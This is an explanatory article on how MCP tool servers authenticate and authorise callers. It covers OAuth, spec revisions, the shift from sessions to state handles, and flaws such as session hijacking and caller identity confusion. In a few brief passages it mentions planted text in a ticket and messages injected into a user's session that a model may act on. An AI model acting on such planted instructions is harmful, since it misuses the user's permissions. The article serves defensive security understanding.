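# Authentication, authorisation and attribution in AI tool-integration protocols

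## How does an AI agent reach a tool, and whose identities are involved?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, what to do on somebody's behalf. The model itself only produces text, so it needs a connection to another system to look up an order or change a record. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, replaces those connectors with one common format through which AI applications call outside tools and read outside data. In their release announcement of 28 July 2026, the project's maintainers put downloads of its four main software development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated build systems account for some of those downloads, so the figure doesn't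 measure the number of users, but a great deal of software now contains MCP code.

Fetching a weather forecast over such a connection raises few questions about identity, but closing a customer's complaint or issuing a refund raises questions about on whose behalf the request is made, whether that person may make it, and who will be accountable for it later. An ordinary website settles most of this with a login, because the person's browser connects to the site directly. With MCP, a model and at least two other programs sit between the person and the record.

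### One ticket, from request to database

In an invented example, Ines, who works on a company's support desk, types "Close ticket 4821, the customer has had the refund" into an AI assistant.

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host is the AI application, here the assistant on Ines's screen. It runs the conversation with the model, applies security policies and handles the user's consent. The client is a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so an assistant connected to a ticket system, a calendar and a file store runs three clients. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. It receives only what its client sends, and the full conversation stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the ticket server never receives Ines's sentence,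 only the call that the model made from it.

Before any of this, the client has asked the server for its list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a plain-language description and the arguments the tool expects. The host gives the model the list, and the model picks `close_ticket` and fills in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers to keep a person in the loop who can refuse a call, for instance through a confirmation prompt. If Ines clicks "allow" in the host, none of the standard fields in the resulting message records the click.

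The client then sends the tool call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_ticket",
    "arguments": {
      "ticket_id": "4821",
      "resolution": "refund issued"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "SupportAssistant",
        "version": "2.3.0"
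      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The outer format is JSON-RPC, a general convention for asking another program to run a named operation. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` block contains the protocol version, the client's name and version, and a list of optional features the client supports, which is empty here.

Nothing in this message proves that Ines asked for anything. The closest thing to an identity is the `clientInfo` field, which is self-reported and unverified according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The field is meant for display, logging and debugging, and the *Overview* advises developers not to base security decisions on it. Anyone who can write the message can put "SupportAssistant" in it. Even a true value would identify only the software, which the whole support desk may share.

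Proof of identity has to come from somewhere other than the body of the message. An argument such as `requested_by` is not proof, because the model fills in the arguments and can get a name wrong or copy one from text that somebody planted in the ticket. Asking the user directly does not help much either. MCP allows a server to answer a call by requesting more input, which the host can collect through a form. In the protocol's example, the form requests a GitHub username and the reply is "octocat", which anyone could have typed.

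The server checks the arguments and runs something like `UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 4821` over a database connection that it opened with its own login, say `mcp_app`. This is a service account, a shared, non-personal login that a program uses on a backend system. The database changes the row, the server returns a short result, and the model tells Ines that the ticket is closed. If the database logs the change, it does so under the name `mcp_app`.

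### Two ways to carry the message

How much the missing proof matters depends on how the message travels. MCP defines two standard transports.

In the first, stdio (short for standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and writes messages to it one line at a time. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) provides no header layer, so the server can learn about a call only from the message body or the environment its process runs in. Client and server do not authenticate each other. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?*, a developers' guide to the subject, compares this to piping a request into a command-line program, which implicitly treats whoever started it as the user. The server takes its credentials for other systems from environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. The credential is often an API key, a secret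 string that a service accepts in place of a login. The ticket system can tell Ines's calls from a colleague's only if she has her own key, rather than one shared by the whole desk.

The second transport, Streamable HTTP, makes the server an independent process that many clients can reach at one web address. Each call is a separate web request. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that a stdio server shares its host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server is a network service and needs the same authentication and access control as any other web application.

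The distinction depends on the transport and has little to do with physical distance. An HTTP server on Ines's own laptop still listens for connections, and a malicious website can use an attack called DNS rebinding to get her browser to send requests to it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check which site a browser request came from. It also recommends proper authentication for all connections.

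HTTP does have a place for credentials, in the headers sent before the body. Ines's call would carry `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: close_ticket`, which repeat parts of the body so that network equipment can route the request without reading the body. A third header, `Authorization`, can hold evidence of who or what is calling.

Each request must carry that evidence itself. Until the revision of 28 July 2026, an MCP client began with a handshake, and a server could treat the requests that followed as a single session. The maintainers removed both, and a server must no longer infer the client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection. However, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript kit still uses the 2025-era protocol unless a developer opts in to the new one.

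### The four identities

In security engineering, a principal is any party that a system can identify and hold to permissions. Closing ticket 4821 involves four principals.

| Principal | In the example | What can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Ines | Her login with her employer |
| The AI application or agent | The assistant, acting through its client | An identifier registered with whoever issues its credentials |
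| The tool server | The ticket server | Its web address; over stdio, the program that the host launched |
| The backend account | `mcp_app` | The password or key that the server holds |

Real deployments can have longer chains. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical one as a user, a host, one or more clients and servers, separate services that issue credentials, and the databases and other systems behind them, sometimes spread over several organisations.

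The AI application is the hardest of the four to identify, because "the agent" may mean the product, the copy that Ines uses, or one particular run of it. If she starts two runs and planted text misleads one of them, both present the same credentials unless somebody has issued separate ones. The same problem arises between different applications that share one registered identifier. Stack Overflow warns that nobody can then tell them apart, and that cached permissions may let one see another's data.

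The server should check who is calling when it receives Ines's request, but it then becomes a caller itself to the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a server may accept credentials from the client while logging in separately to that service. The MCP specification governs only the first of these logins, so the server may have good evidence about Ines that is missing from its connection to the database.

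### Three questions about one call

Three terms cover what a system may want to establish about the call.

Authentication means establishing which principal is making a request, such as whether a call comes from Ines, a colleague, or a stranger who has found the server's address. Authorisation means deciding whether that principal may do what the request asks. Ines may be allowed to close her own team's tickets but not the fraud department's. Attribution means establishing afterwards which principal caused an action, for example when the customer complains three weeks later that no refund arrived and a manager wants to find out who closed the ticket.

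A system can get one of authentication, authorisation and attribution right and still fail at another. A server that accepts one key from the whole support desk can reasonably authorise a call (holders of this key may close tickets) without identifying which holder sent it. Another server may authenticate Ines properly and then run any tool for her, even on fraud tickets. A third may get both of these right but keep no record, leaving the manager with only the database log, which shows `mcp_app`.

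When a model is involved, an action can also be correctly attributed to more than one party. Suppose Ines had asked for ticket 4812 and the model wrote 4821. Ines made the request, the model chose the number and the server changed the row. A log that recorded only Ines's name would be accurate, but it would lead the manager to think the mistake was hers.

### What OAuth adds

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, an established family of web standards, to grant access, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes supporting it optional. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data asked for that person's password. This gave it full access to the account, and the person could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*,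 the current draft of the standard, give the example of a budgeting service that reads a customer's bank transactions. The customer logs in at the bank, and the bank gives the service a separate, limited credential called an access token.

OAuth assigns four roles. The resource owner can grant access to something; in the ticket example that is Ines, within the limits that her employer sets. The client is the application that wants access, and the MCP client takes this role. The resource server holds the protected thing and accepts tokens, which is the part the MCP server plays. The authorisation server checks who the resource owner is and issues the tokens. In the usual case with a person present, the exchange goes like this:

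1. The client sends a request without a token. The ticket server refuses it and tells the client where to find the details of its authorisation server.
2. The client opens Ines's browser at the authorisation server and names the ticket server as the place where it means to use the token.
3. Ines logs in there and approves the access. Her password never reaches the assistant.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client exchanges it for an access token.
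5. The client puts the token in the `Authorization` header of every request from then on, after the word `Bearer`.

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, without proof that it was issued to them. Stack Overflow likens it to a car key. If Ines's token leaks into a log file, the finder can close tickets with it until it expires, and the server will treat the finder's calls as hers. Hardt and colleagues recommend binding a token to its sender, who must then also prove possession of a secret.

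One property that limits the damage is the token's scope, a named limit on what the token permits, such as `tickets:write`. OAuth itself defines no scopes; the authorisation server defines them and the resource server has to enforce them. If the assistant holds only `tickets:read` and tries to change a ticket, the ticket server should refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask Ines for broader approval.

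A token's audience is the server it was issued for, and only that server should accept it. Checking the audience prevents an attack that Jones and Hardt (2012) describe in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, in which someone takes a token meant for one server and uses it at another that wrongly accepts it. If the ticket server didn't check the audience, the operator of an untrustworthy calendar server could take the token that Ines's assistant sent and use it at the ticket server. MCP servers that support authorisation must therefore reject any token not issued for them.

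A valid token may still not identify Ines to the ticket server. Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth is an authorisation protocol and does not define what user authentication requires; OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on top of it, does. A token may be a signed packet of information or a meaningless string that the server looks up, and an application can also use OAuth to obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. If a token has the right audience and the scope `tickets:write`, the server has established that the bearer may change tickets. But everyone on the desk has the same scope, so to enforce a rule that Ines may close only her own team's tickets, the server also needs her identity.

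## What must a tool server know about its caller, and why is checking optional?

The ticket server must identify Ines as the caller before it can apply a rule about her team's tickets, but no revision of MCP has ever required it to do so. Since March 2025 the specification has included detailed instructions for checking a caller's token, but those instructions have always begun by making authorisation optional. A server can therefore accept calls from anybody who finds its address and still conform to MCP.

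MCP uses the same capitalised words as other internet standards to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice open. Some MUST rules apply only to servers that meet a condition, and nearly all of MCP's strict rules on identity are of this kind.

### Five revisions

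The maintainers name each revision by its date.

| Revision | Must a server authorise callers? | Strict rules for those that support authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | The specification doesn't cover it | None |
| 26 March 2025 | No, optional | Use OAuth 2.1; send a token with every request; validate it |
| 18 June 2025 | No, optional | Publish where the authorisation server is; name the target server when requesting a token; reject tokens issued for other servers |
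| 25 November 2025 | No, optional | June's core rules stay; client metadata documents arrive as a recommendation |
| 28 July 2026 | No, optional | Check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one; never reuse client credentials at another authorisation server |

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated November 2024, left authentication and authorisation out of the core specification, though the maintainers were considering ways to introduce them. Clients and servers could agree on a scheme of their own. On the front page of the same revision, Model Context Protocol (2024) said that developers SHOULD build consent flows and access controls, but acknowledged that MCP could not enforce such principles at the protocol level. A ticket server at that time had to follow rules about message format and how to open a connection, but none about who was opening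 it.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol added an authorisation framework using OAuth 2.1, which sets the rules for checking callers. The same changelog lists the Streamable HTTP transport, the current way of reaching a server over a network (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Under the March text, a server that requires authorisation must answer any request that lacks proof of it with the HTTP status 401. The client then starts the OAuth exchange and must use a safeguard called PKCE. It generates a secret and sends only a scrambled version when it asks for a one-time code. It reveals the secret when it trades the code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The client must then send the token with every request, even within one session, so a session ID can't replace the token.

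The March text also describes two kinds of properly authorised caller. The first is a person who logs in, and the token identifies that person. The second is an application acting for itself. Model Context Protocol (2025) gives the example of an agent that checks a particular shop's stock and has no need to impersonate the end user.

*What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, from Descope, a company that sells identity software, calls the June 2025 revision the authorisation overhaul. In the March example, the MCP server issued its own tokens. From June, the server is a resource server, which accepts tokens but does not issue them, and the authorisation server may be a separate system. In the ticket example, the company's existing login service can therefore issue the tokens. The ticket server publishes a short document, its protected resource metadata, that names the login service.

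The client must put the ticket server's address in a `resource` parameter, both when it asks for approval and when it asks for the token. This revision introduced the explicit audience check and banned passing Ines's token on to another system behind the ticket server. To call such a system, the ticket server must get a separate token.

This scheme depends on a third party, the authorisation server. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), clients must always send the `resource` parameter, but it ties a token to its audience only if the authorisation server supports it. An authorisation server that ignores the parameter may issue a token that doesn't name the ticket server. The ticket server must then refuse the token or confirm in some other way that it was the intended recipient, so a company may have to change its authorisation server before its MCP servers can follow the rule.

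The November 2025 revision dealt mainly with how the authorisation server identifies the client. Under OAuth, an application normally registers with that server beforehand, but an assistant may connect to a tool server its user has only just found. The March and June texts recommended automatic registration, in which the client asks the authorisation server for an identifier when it connects. The November revision made this optional (MAY) and recommended client ID metadata documents instead.

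With these, the client's identifier is a web address. The client's maker publishes a short file there with the client's name and the addresses to which the login service may send the user back. The login service fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the file's address. A stranger can type any name into `clientInfo` but can't easily publish a file on another company's domain, so the file is better evidence of which software is asking.

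The evidence is weaker for programs on a user's own computer. They often receive the login reply at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine" and that other programs on the machine can also use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that the documents can't prevent impersonation there on their own. Authorisation servers must display the hostname of the return address, and should show an extra warning if the client uses only `localhost`. The login service still has to identify Ines, because the document identifies only the assistant.

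The July 2026 revision added a defence against the mix-up attack. Suppose Ines's assistant uses the company's login service for the ticket server and a criminal's authorisation server for a free calendar tool. The criminal tries to get the assistant to send the criminal's server a one-time code that the company's login service issued. To prevent this, the client records which authorisation server it expects an answer from before it opens the browser. The reply can contain a field, `iss`, that names the issuer. The client compares the two values character by character and discards the reply if they differ. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that the attack is more prevalent in MCP because a single client typically deals with many servers.

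The check is incomplete because authorisation servers SHOULD send the field but don't have to. Clients must compare the field when it is present, and must reject a reply without it if the server has advertised that it sends it. If the server neither advertises the field nor sends it, the client may proceed. The maintainers expect to make sending it a MUST in a future revision.

### Is OAuth mandatory?

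Some accounts of MCP describe OAuth as compulsory. For example, Hyrax (2026) wrote on its company blog that the November 2025 revision had made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for HTTP-based servers and that most deployments did not comply.

This reading has a basis in the text. The first numbered requirement of March 2025 is that MCP "auth implementations" must implement OAuth 2.1. From June, the list also requires MCP servers to publish protected resource metadata, without stating a condition. A developer who starts reading at the numbered list finds a series of strict rules.

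The Model Context Protocol text of 28 July 2026 keeps the same wording under the heading "Protocol Requirements": "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations." Implementations that do support authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth specification if they use HTTP, and SHOULD NOT if they use stdio. Those using any other transport MUST follow the established security practice for it.

For an HTTP server the rules therefore apply in steps:

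1. The developer chooses whether to support authorisation at all.
2. If the answer is yes, the developer should follow MCP's OAuth rules.
3. A developer who follows them must use the resource metadata, the audience check and the rest.

Two other passages fit this reading. The Model Context Protocol's July overview still lets clients and servers negotiate their own authentication, as the 2024 text did. In June 2025 the maintainers also narrowed the OAuth 2.1 rule, which now applies to authorisation servers instead of "auth implementations" in general. A ticket server that accepts one shared key from the whole support desk goes against a recommendation but does not break a requirement.

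"Mandatory" is accurate in a narrower sense, because OAuth is the only method the specification describes for HTTP. A developer who wants any standard client to be able to log in has to use OAuth.

The number of servers that count as non-compliant depends on whether the specification is read as making OAuth mandatory. If OAuth is mandatory, every open HTTP server breaches the specification. If it is optional, as the text supports, an open server may be badly exposed but still compliant. A survey that reports "non-compliance" therefore needs to separate servers with no authorisation from servers that support it but get the required checks wrong.

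### What replaced the session

Under the November 2025 revision, a client first sent an `initialize` message with its name, protocol version and capabilities. The server could answer with an `Mcp-Session-Id`, such as `1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b`, which the client then had to repeat in every later request. The handshake was compulsory, but developers could choose whether to issue an ID and whether to store anything under it (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*).

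The server could use the ID to group requests that belonged together, but not to identify whose they were. A careful developer could record Ines's identity when the session began and reject the ID if anyone else used it, but had to build that check themselves.

The maintainers had other reasons for removing sessions. The session ID tied each client to the copy of the server that issued it, so operators of large services had to route each client back to the same machine or give all the machines a shared store. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, adds that they still had no consistent meaning across clients after more than a year in the specification. That would also have made them a poor basis for identity, since developers could not assume that a session corresponded to one person or even one conversation.

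Each request must now state its protocol version and the client's capabilities, and it SHOULD also give the client's name and version. A server must reject, with HTTP status 400, any request that lacks the protocol version or the capabilities, but under the core rules it may serve a caller that offers no evidence of identity.

The Model Context Protocol's July release post describes each request as carrying "client identity", but this is only the self-reported name in `clientInfo`, which doesn't authenticate anyone.

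Under the new rules, a server must not assume that requests sent over one connection, or to one local stdio process, belong to the same conversation, because a client may mix unrelated requests on one channel. A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a state handle. For example, a shopping tool returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item.

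Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of one of these handles as authentication. It only recommends, as a SHOULD, that servers bind the handle to the authenticated user, although this binding prevents one caller from using another's state.

Removing sessions also led the maintainers to drop task listing. In the experimental version of November 2025, a client could ask a server to list its long-running tasks, but the maintainers saw no safe way to limit that list without sessions. To return only the caller's tasks, a server must know who the caller is, and the protocol can't guarantee this because authorisation is optional. A client now has to keep the handle of each task it needs to track.

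### The NSA's finding, and what July changed

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published on 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency finds that the protocol does not define how to associate a session with an identity, and that doing so is "at the discretion of the implementor". Operators can set up clients, servers and hosts to handle data without any access control. The agency adds that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often don't enforce roles, such as roles that separate the rights to create, read, update and delete records. It gives no figures for how common these problems are.

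The NSA also finds that MCP has no support for exchanging role-based permissions when a connection is set up. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator gives permissions to a role and then gives the role to people. Ines might hold the role "support agent", which allows her to read and update tickets but not delete them. MCP had no standard field for her client to present that role or for the server to reply with its permissions.

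Such a field would not have been enough by itself. If the client had written "support agent" into the handshake, the server could not have verified the role any more than it could verify the client's name. The role would have to come from a party the server trusts, for example inside a token signed by the company's login service. OAuth allows this, but MCP's authorisation text doesn't define how to express a role.

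The NSA cites and describes the November 2025 revision. The maintainers froze the release candidate of the next revision on 21 May, the day after the agency's press release, and published the final text on 28 July. Some of the NSA's findings no longer apply to the current text.

The July text has no protocol session to tie to a person, so the NSA's sentence doesn't literally apply to it. But developers still decide whether to authenticate each request, and the text only recommends binding a state handle to a user. It does ban treating a handle as authentication, which would be the crudest mistake. In deployments that use authorisation, every request must carry a token, but that rule dates from March 2025.

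The protocol no longer has a handshake in which a client and server could exchange information about roles. Its reserved fields for each request cover such things as version, software capabilities (for example, whether the client can answer a server's request for more input), logging level and tracing, but none is for a user, a role or a permission. The nearest equivalent to a permission is still the scope, and in July the maintainers clarified how a client adds new scopes to the ones it already holds. But the protocol sets no common list of scopes, so `tickets:write` on one server may permit something quite different on another.

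Authentication remained optional in July. The maintainers did add optional extensions for companies. According to Model Context Protocol's index, one of them provides central access control through the company's identity provider, the system that holds its employees' accounts. That could give Ines's employer more control over which servers she uses, but only where both the client and the server support the extension.

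The agency's criticism that the core specification requires nothing about the lifecycle of tokens, and only recommends expiry and rotation, was too broad even in May. The June 2025 text already required authorisation servers to replace the refresh tokens (long-lived credentials used to get new access tokens) that they issue to clients that can't keep a secret. It also required servers to refuse expired tokens. The criticism is fair about how long access tokens may last, since the specification only recommends short lifetimes.

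Not every running system follows the July text. The official TypeScript kit defaults to the older protocol and leaves the new authorisation requirements off until a developer opts in, according to the Model Context Protocol migration guide. Developers can enable the requirements with either generation of the protocol. On release day, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its products, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The NSA's description of sessions therefore remains relevant for servers and clients that still use them.

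### Why the clause stayed optional

The clause gives no reason for making checking optional. Some of the background is documented, but its connection to the word OPTIONAL is mostly inferred.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body to which Anthropic donated MCP, describes the protocol's original setting as a single AI application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a local server process over stdio. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* likewise describes users at first downloading servers and running them on their own machines. If Ines starts a program on her own laptop, a browser login between the assistant and that program adds little, because the operating system already runs both under her account. This explains why the maintainers advise against applying the OAuth rules to stdio servers, but not why an HTTP server on the open internet is also free to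 skip authorisation.

The MCP specification also leaves some of the work to other systems. It places authorisation at the transport level, uses existing web standards for it, and leaves the internal workings of authorisation servers out of scope. The charter of an MCP interest group classes the way a host application logs in its own users as "a host concern, not a protocol concern". This suggests that the maintainers expected other layers to do some of the checking. A company may already have a gateway that authenticates all traffic before it reaches any server, and a rule that every server MUST check its callers could force the company to do the same work twice.

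The 2024 statement that MCP can't enforce security principles at the protocol level is true of any written standard, so it only partly explains why checking is optional. The maintainers impose strict duties elsewhere, such as requiring servers to reject a request that lacks a protocol version, and they keep a suite of conformance tests. A test could check whether a server refuses a call without a token, but it would be much harder to test whether the server makes the right decision about Ines and the fraud department's tickets.

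In the July release post, the maintainers report that, judging from a year of discussions, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The specification also adopts only a subset of the OAuth standards, partly for simplicity. It is plausible that the maintainers kept the clause optional to spare developers this work, since the author of a small tool would otherwise need a login service, a metadata document and code to validate tokens before answering a first request.

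Checking may be optional because some servers, such as one that publishes weather forecasts, have nothing to protect. The maintainers don't give this reason, so it too is an inference, but the authorisation text describes a way to reach "restricted MCP servers", which implies that there are unrestricted ones. The NSA warns that a developer might deploy a weather server without restrictions, and somebody might later repurpose it to handle sensitive data about the people or assets at a location. The server could then become dangerous without anyone revisiting the decision to leave it open.

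The variety of clients probably mattered as well. A strict rule would have shut out every client that could not complete an OAuth login, and the revisions show how hard that login was to get right. The maintainers have supported three ways for a client to obtain an identifier, and in July they had to correct a common failure in which authorisation servers mistook desktop programs for websites and refused their return addresses. If authorisation had become compulsory in March 2025, much of this would not yet have worked reliably, though this reason for leaving it optional weakens as the software improves.

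These reasons make a good case for exempting local programs and public information, but a weaker one for exempting a remote server that can close tickets or issue refunds. The clause doesn't distinguish between them. The March 2025 revision of MCP introduced annotations that could help, which let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But the revision's authorisation rules don't refer to these annotations, so authorisation is optional even for a tool marked as destructive.

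### How Agent2Agent divides the duty

Agent2Agent (A2A), a related protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets agents pass work to other agents, whereas MCP connects them to tools. Version 0.3 of its specification, from July 2025, also handles credentials at the HTTP layer and keeps identity out of the message body. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a description of itself that can list the kinds of login it accepts, such as an API key or OAuth. The receiving agent must authenticate every incoming request against its declared requirements.

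A2A therefore requires agents to check their callers but lets them choose the method, whereas MCP specifies a method in detail but makes checking optional. The difference is smaller in practice, because an A2A agent card doesn't have to list any login requirement, and an agent that declares none has little to check a caller against. One advantage of A2A is that callers and auditors can read in the card what an agent claims to require, while an MCP client usually finds out by sending a request and seeing whether the server refuses it.

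## How can one caller act with permission given to another?

An MCP server that authenticates its callers can still let one of them use another's access. Servers often keep items for a caller between requests, such as a login record, a half-finished order or a key to another service. If the server doesn't record who each item belongs to, anyone who can supply an item's identifier can use it, and sometimes anyone who can reach the server can. With identity binding, the server ties each item to one authenticated principal and refuses to let any other principal use it.

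### A session ID as proof of identity

Ana and Ben are invented employees of a company that runs an MCP server for purchasing. The server follows the November 2025 revision and uses sessions. Ana may approve orders up to £5,000, while Ben may only read them. When Ana's assistant connects, the server verifies her access token, opens a session, saves her approval limit in it and returns a session ID. Ben later finds that ID in a log file and attaches it to his own request to approve an order.

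A badly built server looks up the session, finds Ana's limit and approves the order without requiring a token, so the session ID works as a password. It may keep working after the company revokes Ana's token, because the session can stay open. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication*, a test description from a security-testing company, therefore advises developers to end a session when its token expires and to limit sessions to, for example, 15 to 60 minutes. The client also affected how long a leaked ID stayed useful. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open for as long as the application ran.

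A server can make the same mistake even if it requires a valid token on every request. For example, Ben sends his own token with Ana's session ID. The server correctly identifies the caller as Ben, then opens Ana's session without checking whether it belongs to him.

MCP's official Python development kit had this fault. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how the kit found sessions by ID alone on both of its HTTP transports, so Ben could send a request in Ana's session if he had its ID. The reply would go to Ben on Streamable HTTP, but to Ana's client on the older transport. OSV rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. The IDs are random, so Ben would have to get Ana's from somewhere, such as a log or network traffic. Version 1.27.2 records who created each session and answers anyone else as if the session did not exist.

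Only two of the ten official kits, C# and Go, bound sessions to users, according to a March 2026 advisory about the Ruby kit, GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026). Most of the others checked only that a session ID existed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), someone with a stolen ID could run tools in the victim's session through the Ruby kit, and the victim would hardly be able to tell.

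If a session is not bound to a user, Ben can also send messages to Ana's assistant. Large services run several copies of a server that share a queue, and if the queue labels messages only by session ID, Ben can add a message to Ana's session. Her assistant receives it as though it came from the server, and the model may act on it with her permissions. The Model Context Protocol guidance for the November 2025 revision recommends labelling queued data with the user ID as well as the session ID.

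### A state handle without an owner

The same fault can arise with the state handles that replaced sessions in July 2026. Suppose Ana's assistant starts an order and the server returns the handle `ord_7f3k`. Ana pastes the conversation into a team chat. Ben copies the handle and tells his own assistant to change the delivery address and submit the order. The server verifies Ben's token, finds the order and charges it to Ana's budget.

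The server has arguably followed every mandatory rule. It verified the request and authenticated Ben by his token, not by the handle. It skipped only a recommended step, checking whether the order was his.

Handles leak more easily than session IDs did, because a session ID travelled in a header that users rarely saw, while a handle is ordinary text in the conversation. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another. He argues that this increases exposure without creating a new kind of vulnerability, since a leaked session ID already allowed the same misuse.

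Alexander's remedy is to treat a handle as a name, which identifies something without granting access to it. The address of a Google document appears in browser histories and emails, but Google decides who may open the document by checking the reader's account. An MCP server can do the same if its callers log in. If they don't, the handle is a bearer token, because the server has nothing else to check. For such servers, Alexander advises giving handles a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes them impractical to guess. The protocol does not require this.

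Alexander also reports a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP repositories. In 90.0% of them the developers' own code did not use the session ID, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. Few servers therefore had data like Ana's order that could be lost through a session. The other servers could still have the Python kit's fault, however, because the kit handled sessions separately from the developers' own code.

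### Tying stored state to its owner

The repair takes four steps:

1. On every request, the server verifies the token, including its expiry date and audience.
2. It takes the user ID from the verified token and ignores any ID in the tool's arguments.
3. It stores the order under the user ID and the handle together.
4. When a call arrives with a handle, it looks for that handle under the caller's own ID and refuses the call if it finds nothing.

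In simplified code, the last tool call in Ben's attempt would look like this:

```python
def submit_order(request, handle):
    token = verify(request.headers["Authorization"])  # failure: HTTP 401
    owner = (token.issuer, token.subject)             # who logged in, and where
    order = orders.get((owner, handle))
    if order is None:
        return "No such order"
    return order.submit()
```

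The server stores Ana's order under her ID and the handle `ord_7f3k`. When Ben requests `ord_7f3k`, the server looks under his ID and that handle and finds nothing. It gives the same reply as for an order that never existed, so Ben can't tell whether the handle is real. Guessing or stealing a handle doesn't get him the order, because he would also need Ana's token.

The maintainers require only part of this procedure. The session rules in the table were already in the Model Context Protocol guidance of June 2025, and the handle rules come from the current guidance.

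| Step | Session IDs, to November 2025 | State handles, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every request | MUST, if the server implements authorisation | MUST, if the server implements authorisation |
| Never accept the identifier as proof of identity | MUST NOT | MUST NOT |
| Make the identifier hard to predict | MUST | SHOULD |
| Bind it to the authenticated user | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Refuse it from anyone else | Follows from binding | SHOULD |
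| Let it expire | Suggested | Suggested |

The rule on predictability became weaker in July, although people are now more likely to see the identifier. The change matters a great deal for a server that does not bind its handles, but little for one that does, because guessing a bound handle gains Ben nothing.

Developers also have to decide which identity to bind to. The guidance uses the user's ID, so Ana can begin an order in one assistant and finish it in another. The repaired Python kit uses the application's OAuth client ID, plus the user's ID and the login service that issued it if the server's token-checking code supplies them. This also keeps Ana's applications apart, which would help if one were malicious. But if the user's ID is missing, the kit can only tell applications apart. OSV warns about hosted assistants and gateways in which many people share one client ID. Without user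 IDs, Ana and Ben would look like the same principal there, and the binding would allow Ben's request.

Binding a handle to one user also prevents legitimate sharing. Alexander wants people to be able to share work with a colleague by passing on its handle. A server can allow sharing if it keeps a list of permitted users for each order and checks the caller's verified ID against it. Ana would have to add Ben to the list herself, and pasting the handle into a chat would not be enough.

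MCP has a related problem with `requestState`, a field that lets a server pause work while it asks the user for more information. If the server needs Ana to confirm a large order, it can put its notes on the order in `requestState`, send them to her client and get them back with her answer, without storing anything itself. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the returned field as if an attacker had written it. If the contents affect access or business decisions, the server must also protect them cryptographically so that it can detect tampering.

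The seal proves that the server wrote the notes, but not that it wrote them for the person now presenting them. The server SHOULD therefore put the authenticated principal inside the sealed part, along with a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. Ben then can't use Ana's notes, and Ana can't use them to confirm a different order. She could still send the same confirmation twice, so a server that must act only once has to record that it has acted.

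### One login that serves every caller

Another fault lets Ben use Ana's access without a leaked string, which he needed in each of the previous cases. Suppose Ana sets up an MCP server that posts to the company's chat service. The first time she uses it, the server opens a login page, she signs in, and the server saves the chat service's token. Ben's assistant then connects to the same server and asks it to post a message. The server already has a token, so it posts the message from Ana's account.

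Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They find three patterns in the way servers handle authorisation:

- With no check, the server runs any tool call that reaches it. If it holds a powerful credential, every caller has the use of it.
- With a cached check, the server authorises once, saves the result and applies it to all later calls. This is what happened to Ana.
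- With a check bound to the caller, the server asks for new authorisation when somebody new calls. Ben would have to sign in to the chat service himself.

Only the last pattern separates the callers. The cached check confirms only that somebody once authorised the server. It is easy to mistake for the last pattern because Ana had to log in, the server holds a valid token and the code contains a check.

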